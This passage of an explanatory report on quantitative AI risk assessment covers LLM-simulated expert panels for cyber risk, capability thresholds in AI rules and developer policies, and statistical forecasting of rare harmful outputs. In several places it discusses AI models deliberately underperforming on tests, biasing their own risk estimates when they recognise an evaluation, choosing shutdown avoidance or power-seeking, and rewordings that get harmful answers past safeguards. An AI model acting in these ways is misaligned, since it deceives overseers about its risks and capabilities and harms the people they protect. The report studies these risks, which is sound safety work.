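3. Weigh the arguments and choose one probability.
4. Compare that probability with the no-AI figure, both as a ratio and as a difference, ask whether it makes sense, and revise anything that doesn't.
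5. Give a final probability, a minimum, a maximum, and the confidence that the true average lies between them.

According to the cyber study, the model also analyses its interval and what the interval would imply. But in the published prompt for probabilities, the questions in step 4 are all about the central estimate. The prompt includes no question about how the true value could exceed the maximum, which is the most important question for an upper bound.

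In early trials, a second round of estimates didn't noticeably improve the results, so SaferAI used one round. A human cybersecurity expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

SaferAI also tested this kind of human review. It gave an expert a scenario with 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. But SaferAI had warned the expert that some values might be false, and the changes were large, including one from 90% to 25%. The test doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice that the upper end of an estimate is too low when the central estimate is plausible.

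### From estimates to a loss distribution

The next step is to fit a curve to each expert's numbers. For quantities, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m, a maximum b, and a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

This choice limits the tail. Even in the most skewed PERT distribution, the 0.999 quantile is at most 1.7 times the 0.95 quantile, and the maximum is at most 2.2 times. If an expert's 0.95 quantile for the average damage per attack is $10 million, the fitted distribution has a 0.999 quantile of no more than $16.6 million and gives zero probability to damage above about $22 million. A lognormal distribution with the same 0.95 quantile and a median of $1 million would have a 0.999 quantile of about $76 million.

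A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the factors, and each run takes all its values from the curves of one randomly chosen expert. An expert who thinks AI will help criminals at every stage therefore produces some runs in which all the factors are high. This makes the pooled tail longer than that of any single factor. Sampling this way can't correct an error that all the experts share, and five roles played by one model probably share many errors.

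The result is a distribution for the *average* annual damage, not for the damage in an actual year. For the ransomware scenario, the human panel's estimates implied a much larger increase in risk from AI than the simulated panel's, in some cases more than ten times as large. Modest differences can produce a large gap because the estimates are multiplied together. If one panel's estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack are all half as high as the other's, its total is an eighth as high.

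The human panel's tail became heavier as the assumed AI system became more capable, while the simulated panel's tail showed no clear pattern. The human panel's result makes sense because nobody had yet observed the most capable level.

Narrow ranges can even reverse the apparent effect of AI. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the best AI systems of late 2025 made attacks less harmful. This was partly because they predicted that AI tools would get in the attackers' way, but they had also replaced wide, lopsided ranges from the no-AI estimates with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Suppose the most likely damage without AI is $1 million, in a range from $0.5 million to $20 million. The PERT mean is $4.1 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.2 million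 but gives a range of $0.6 million to $3 million, the mean falls to $1.4 million.

### What the checks of simulated experts measured

SaferAI published a separate validation study by Quarks, Tlaie Boria and colleagues (2025), *LLM-simulated expert judgement for quantitative AI risk estimation*. The methodology paper summarises its four tests, which appear below with the other main checks:

| Check | Result | Kind of evidence |
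|---|---|---|
| Predict human solving times from descriptions of Cybench tasks (Quarks and colleagues) | Estimates reflected difficulty | Accuracy on a related question |
| Raise the difficulty of the benchmark task (Quarks and colleagues) | Estimated risk rose | Coherence |
| Change the attackers' skill or the defences (Quarks and colleagues) | Estimates moved in a sensible direction | Coherence |
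| Compare with two groups of human experts (Quarks and colleagues) | Close to one group | Agreement |
| Estimate the same AI systems' effect from two different benchmarks (methodology paper) | Within 3.6 percentage points | Coherence |
| Compare with the nine ransomware experts (cyber study) | Probabilities within 6% on average, quantities up to 70% lower | Agreement |
| Predict the benchmark scores of AI systems left out of the data (Lorenz and Fritz) | Average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 points for two leading models | Accuracy on a related question |

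Coherence is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because an estimator that underestimates every risk tenfold can still pass all the coherence tests. The simulated experts also failed some of these tests in the full ransomware model. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, even though the prompt included the assumption that the AI system could solve all the easier ones.

A model's agreement with human experts is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the experts are accurate, and those in the pilot disagreed with each other. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the pilot with simulated panels and found that GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. SaferAI's own simulated experts had seemed closer to the more cautious people. A developer could therefore report "agreement with experts" for either model,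 even though the two models would disagree about the risk.

Lorenz and Fritz provide the best evidence of accuracy, though it isn't fully independent because Fritz also worked on the cyber study. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and had a simulated panel estimate it from the other systems' scores. The panels' estimates were much more accurate than the average of the other scores, which was off by 12 to 20 points. When the researchers also hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlation between the estimates and the true Cybench scores fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the panels had evidently been using prior information about the systems.

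Their ranges were much less reliable than their central estimates. The "plausible" ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time across benchmarks. Lorenz and Fritz caution that these aren't calibrated confidence intervals, and the panels hadn't given them a fixed confidence level. But SaferAI's procedure uses ranges to set the width of each curve. If an analyst treated ranges this unreliable as 90% intervals, the true value would fall outside them two to six times as often as the expected 10%.

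Assigning different roles did little to fix this. In the ransomware scenario, first-round estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After panel members saw a summary of the panel's views, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. The final spread of a one-model panel is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the panel could be. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and at disagreements between models.

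None of these checks compared a stated tail quantile with an outcome. Lorenz and Fritz did ask for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles when they repeated a 2019 survey about how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels had medians of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. But the study compared forecasts only with other forecasts, some for the year 2300, so it can't show whose upper bounds will hold.

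### Missing scenarios and linked factors

Even accurate estimates would cover only part of the total risk. SaferAI's categories of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, but it modelled nine scenarios, weighted towards types of attack that have been common in the past. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. Within each scenario, risk modellers can include a "leak" term for unlisted causes, like the "all other problems" branch of a fault tree, but SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity.

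This is why Jackson and colleagues describe many such models as lower bounds. Upper bounds for nine scenarios don't add up to an upper bound on the total, however carefully each one is estimated, and there is no agreed test for whether a list of scenarios is long enough. A lower bound can help a defender find the main routes to harm or compare two safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

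Most models also treat their factors as independent, although AI capabilities tend to improve together. Linked factors can raise an upper bound several-fold. SaferAI's models leave out some obvious links. For example, more criminals would presumably attempt an attack that succeeded more often. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with its own possible correlation. In a reply to the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers explains that linking distributions with formulas called copulas would give the experts even more numbers to estimate, and isn't sure that the benefit would outweigh the harm if those estimates were poor.

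Leaving out the 45 correlations amounts to estimating each at zero, which is almost certainly too low. Although the worry about asking for all 45 is reasonable, an analyst could at least rerun the simulation with one moderate correlation for all pairs and report how far the upper quantile moves.

The estimates for every scenario start from benchmark results, so the models will understate the risk in all of them if testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities or the system deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues predict in their methodology paper that this possibility would outweigh any other factor if modellers included it.

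### AI systems estimating the danger of AI systems

The same AI system could in principle distort both the benchmark result and the estimate based on it. Jackson and colleagues call the general problem circularity, and much of it can arise without bad intent. If a language model underrates what AI can do, it will probably make the same mistake in every role and scenario. SaferAI's results are weak evidence of this, because the simulated experts rated an AI system that could solve all of Cybench as much less useful to attackers than the human experts did.

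An estimator might also have a stake in the answer, since a high estimate could delay a model's release or lead to tighter controls on it. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may be better at recognising when they are part of an evaluation, and that their estimates may then become strategically biased.

Analysts therefore can't assume that a model will do its best work on a risk estimate. Models could understate risks on purpose, but this doesn't show that they already do.

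Analysts can test for some of this by asking the same question with different stated purposes, such as a release decision and a classroom exercise, and checking whether the upper bound changes. They could also use models from several developers and have people estimate a random sample of the same factors. If all the models shared a bias whatever the stated purpose, analysts could detect it only by comparing the models' estimates with people's, and only if the people's estimates were accurate.

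### The case for using them anyway

Jackson and colleagues don't think circularity rules out simulated experts, because the alternative is often no estimate. Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of harm, and a full human panel for one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues argue that language models need only match human forecasters to be useful, because they cost much less. They also advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

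A rough model can also show people what they disagree about. The LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* quotes an adviser to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study who asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study's error bounds were too narrow, but critics could point this out because its assumptions were published.

Another advantage of simulated panels is that an analyst can find a mistake and run the panel again. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts put the ransom far below the human estimates. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had started from the product of the two, $165,000, although the question was about the payment alone. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were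 within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. But the researchers noticed the mistake because they had human answers to compare with, and eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios have none.

Some of the models' predictions may eventually be tested against real data. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's files. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to see. They also hope to register predictions before studies that measure how much AI helps attackers. Such studies could show whether the central estimates are roughly right, but checking a 1% bound would take many more of them.

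## How dangerous-capability thresholds use judged and measured bounds

AI developers can't wait for such studies, because they release new models every few months and have to decide each time whether the model is safe enough. Many use dangerous-capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a chemical weapon, at which the developer should have stronger safeguards. To apply a threshold, the developer has to estimate how capable or risky the model is, and the estimate may be too low. Some rules therefore require the estimate to be below the threshold by a safety margin. A tail bound is one way to decide how large the margin should be.

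### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, which includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. For most major risks, a developer who signs has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer may also include risk estimates in the definition.

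The code also requires a safety margin. The margin should allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that don't show its full abilities, for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and for people getting around the safeguards. Historical accuracy includes coverage, so a developer whose past upper bounds often failed should keep a wider margin. But the rules on margins don't specify a size, a formula or a confidence level. The developer has to report the margin to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold.

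California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish how they define and assess their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. The definition gives no probability at which a risk becomes material, and the rules for what developers publish don't mention a safety margin or an upper bound.

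Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December 2026, defines thresholds by what AI systems can do and how people use them. One threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Past that threshold, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a "strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy doesn't define "strong" or "significantly" with a probability.

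The policy defines a numerical threshold for one capability, the automation of AI research. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

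OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties its two levels, High and Critical, to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) adds early-warning tests, which are meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches the threshold. This provides a safety margin, but the framework doesn't assign it a probability.

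| Rules | What the threshold describes | Margin or upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Capability, with risk estimates as an option | Margin required, size left to the developer |
| California's SB 53 | Harm, plus capability thresholds that developers choose | Neither |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Capability or usage | A "strong argument", with no numerical bound |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Capability, tied to a level of harm | No numerical margin |
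| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Capability | Early-warning tests |

None of these rules sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues add that the AI Act and SB 53 largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined. The EU code requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts don't agree on what the state of the art is.

### A central estimate below the threshold and a bound above it

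Suppose a developer supplements a capability tier with a risk estimate, as the EU code allows, and sets the threshold at $1 billion a year in additional cyber damage. A panel of simulated experts gives a median of $400 million and a 95% upper bound of $1.6 billion.

The developer will release the model if it compares only the median with the threshold, but not if it requires the 95% bound to be below the threshold. Under the second rule, it releases a model only when the chance of being over the threshold is at most 5%, which makes sense if a wrongful release is 19 times as bad as a needless delay.

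The developer then adds a safeguard that halves the damage. The median falls to $200 million and the bound to $0.8 billion, so the model passes.

But suppose that the panel's "95%" bounds have held only 75% of the time. Language models could plausibly do this badly. On QuantSightBench, GPT-5.4's upper bounds would have had about this coverage if all its misses had been at the top. If the median is right and the logarithm of damage follows a bell curve, the true figures are these:

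| | As stated | With 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding $1 billion, no safeguard | 14% | 33% |
| 95% bound, no safeguard | $1.6 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Chance of exceeding $1 billion, with safeguard | 3% | 22% |
| 95% bound, with safeguard | $0.8 billion | $5.9 billion |

The safeguarded model now fails the test because its chance of exceeding the threshold is more than four times the 5% limit. The developer would need a safeguard that cuts the damage by a factor of 12, not two. The median has to be 29 times lower than the threshold, not four times lower as the stated bound implied. This is one way to quantify the EU code's phrase about historical accuracy, but it works only if the developer has a record of comparable estimates from which to learn the 75%.

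### Why ordinary tests say little about large deployments

The panel's bound is a judgment. For some thresholds, a developer can instead measure a bound by sending the model test queries and counting how often it does something harmful.

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such queries would produce one. This bound doesn't depend on anyone's opinion if the test queries are a random sample of what users will ask. But if users send a billion queries, a rate of 0.3% would mean three million harmful answers. To show directly that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion tests with no harmful answers.

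Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from each query. A language model's answers vary, so a query that fails to produce a harmful answer once might succeed once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they use the highest ones in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a large deployment:

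1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share S of test queries that score at least that high, and fit the line ln S = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which S is 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

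The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S falls in a straight line. This is the same as setting ξ to zero in the tail formula that Pasche and colleagues used for the river Aare, so the forecast is also sensitive to the choice of ξ.

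On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the elicitation probability by the same ratio. In this made-up example, the exponent falls by a third each time, from 6 to 4 to 2.7 and so on:

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test of 1,000 queries |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test of 1,000 queries |
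| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Projection |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Projection |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Projection |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But among a million queries, the riskiest would have roughly a 1-in-15 chance of producing a harmful answer.

Many small risks can also add up. If query i has probability pᵢ of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to elicit a harmful answer.

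### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 subjects. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give one particular harmful reply, because they could calculate this without sampling thousands of answers. From up to 1,000 queries, they forecast three kinds of risk in much larger sets. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so 1 means that a forecast was off by a factor of ten:

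| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The bell curve did worse because it predicted the tail from the whole distribution, which consists mostly of ordinary queries.

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, which is large for a figure that might decide whether a model is released. The errors were also uneven, with about 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability within a factor of ten. If this figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% in larger tests, which used 900 queries to forecast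 90,000.

The method produces a central estimate, not an upper bound. It underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, so its forecasts would have had 66% coverage if used as upper bounds. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. A developer could use conformal correction to add a margin based on the errors of past forecasts, if those forecasts were for similar models and queries.

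A second test used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the system prompt, the text a company uses to set a model up for a particular job. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the small test has made the bad choice more likely than not, and in those cases the average error was 14 points.

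Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since this takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six powers of ten, and they tested at most three. They also fit the line to just ten data points.

### Cheaper estimates of rare outputs

The probability of one particular reply is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful reply, because a model can convey the same information in many ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful reply directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered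 each 10,000 times.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from this altered version, and give each one a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of them is 2,000 times less likely under the original. In 500 samples there will be about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is

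100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000.

With 500 samples from the original model, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. In experiments, importance sampling used a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling to get matching results. It requires access to the model's weights. It also relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful, so the estimate will leave out any kind of harm that the judge misses.

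Angell and colleagues also predicted the chance that a larger set of queries would include one above a given level of risk. If a share F of queries is below that level, the chance that n independent queries include at least one above it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, and their predictions for the other 70% were close. This test was easier than it sounds because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first, and they divided the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request probably appeared in both.

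Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, don't need access to the weights. They studied two costly faults, answers that run past 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves endlessly. A random process strings tokens together into prompts. The researchers send 1,000 of these to the model, keep the 10% with the longest answers, generate variations that do at least as badly, and repeat. The final probability is the product of the shares at each stage. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, it was

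0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%,

or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 queries. GPT-5.4's figure was 1.3%.

In four cases common enough to check by ordinary sampling, the method's average estimates were within the margin of error. But the probability depends heavily on where the prompts come from. When the researchers built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary, the share of overlong answers from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates in actual use.

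*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for developers who want a measured upper bound. People rate how harmful a sample of answers is, and the developer calculates the average rating in, say, the worst 5% of cases. Adding a multiple of the standard error gives an upper confidence bound on that average. The developer then tightens an automatic filter until the bound is below an agreed limit. With enough ratings, the limit holds with the stated confidence even if the filter's own scores are poor, but only if future prompts come from the same population as the rated ones.

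### What breaks the projection

All these methods assume that test queries resemble real ones. Attackers' queries don't, because attackers revise their wording until it works. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the most effective rewording. If someone tries 25 wordings and shares the most effective one online, others can use it too, which changes the distribution of real queries.

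Even a few such people can send most of the dangerous queries. Suppose one query in a million is dangerous, and the developer expects 10 million queries, so it plans for 10 dangerous ones. If 1% of the queries come from people who find dangerous wordings 1,000 times as often, those people alone will send about 100, even if the other 99% of queries match the developer's prediction.

A model may also gain a web browser, a code interpreter or more time to reason after the developer has tested it, and each of these can turn a harmless answer into the first step of a harmful action. Angell and colleagues tested models only on single questions and without extended reasoning. The European Commission lists added tools and more computing power at the time of use among the reasons to update a safety report. Repeating the test after each change would solve much of this problem. Jones and colleagues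 suggest running their forecast continuously on live traffic, which would also reveal some of the ways users adapt.

Tests that understate what a model can do are harder to correct for, and they would also distort SaferAI's risk models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists hidden capabilities and greater awareness of testing among its limitations. More queries don't help, because they reduce only the statistical error, not the bias from a model that performs below its ability on every test.

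### How quickly a ceiling can fail

Developers and regulators often judge what the next model will be able to do by what earlier models couldn't do. A single new model can prove such a judgment wrong. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%, which would have broken a ceiling of, say, 10% based on earlier models' results. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale.

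Suppose an earlier model failed to take over a simulated company network in all ten independent runs. The 95% upper bound on its success rate would be 26%, the same as for ten seed questions with no exceedances. This bound is sound for the earlier model but doesn't apply to the next one, because the two models' results aren't exchangeable. A pass-or-fail test also gives little warning, since a model that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that never starts. Testers could instead record how many stages of the attack each model completes, for the same reason that Jones and colleagues measure elicitation probabilities instead of counting harmful answers.

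### Whether thresholds should be numbers

Supporters of numerical limits on risk can point out that verbal claims are vague. In its report's headings, Anthropic calls severe, widespread and undetected misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developer didn't intend) "very unlikely", based on narrower claims that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Two readers may both accept the "very unlikely" claim even though one takes it to mean 10% and the other 0.1%. Nobody can score such a claim afterwards or work out how several of them combine.

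Numbers also make different risks comparable. Jackson and colleagues argue that without probabilities, it is hard to decide which safeguards to fund first or to compare policies. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with its own approach, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Another argument for numerical limits is that they can be combined across companies. With verbal standards, every company could honestly call its own risk low, and nobody would notice the total. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code assumed that its rules for the riskiest models would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. If 15 companies each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 14% a year. To keep the total at 1%, a regulator would have to hold each company to about 0.07%.

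The main argument against numerical limits is that nobody can check whether a developer meets them. Verifying a 1-in-1,000 bound takes about 3,000 independent cases without a failure, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. A developer under commercial pressure could choose assumptions that bring its estimate below the limit, and the result would look more scientific than it is. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the think tank GovAI welcomes the company's new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A company's numerical estimate of its own risk has the same weakness.

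Critics also doubt that the methods carry over from other industries. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a pump can fail, but Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error, so an analysis of known failures may leave out the important ones. Capability thresholds avoid some of this problem, because testers don't have to work out every way someone might misuse a model before they observe whether it completes a task.

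These objections are strongest against a rule that makes release depend on a single estimated probability. They are weaker against using numbers to set the margin around a capability threshold, because there a developer can at least compare its past forecasts of test results with the next model's actual results. The developer would have to publish those forecasts in advance, including the upper bounds, and tests of new models would then show within months how often the bounds had failed.

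Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn from the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, that prohibits certain dangers because it treats them as intolerable at any probability. This approach would remove the argument over whether a probability of 1% or 0.1% is acceptable. But someone would still have to decide whether a particular model has the prohibited ability, and the test they use might miss, say, 5% of the models that have it.
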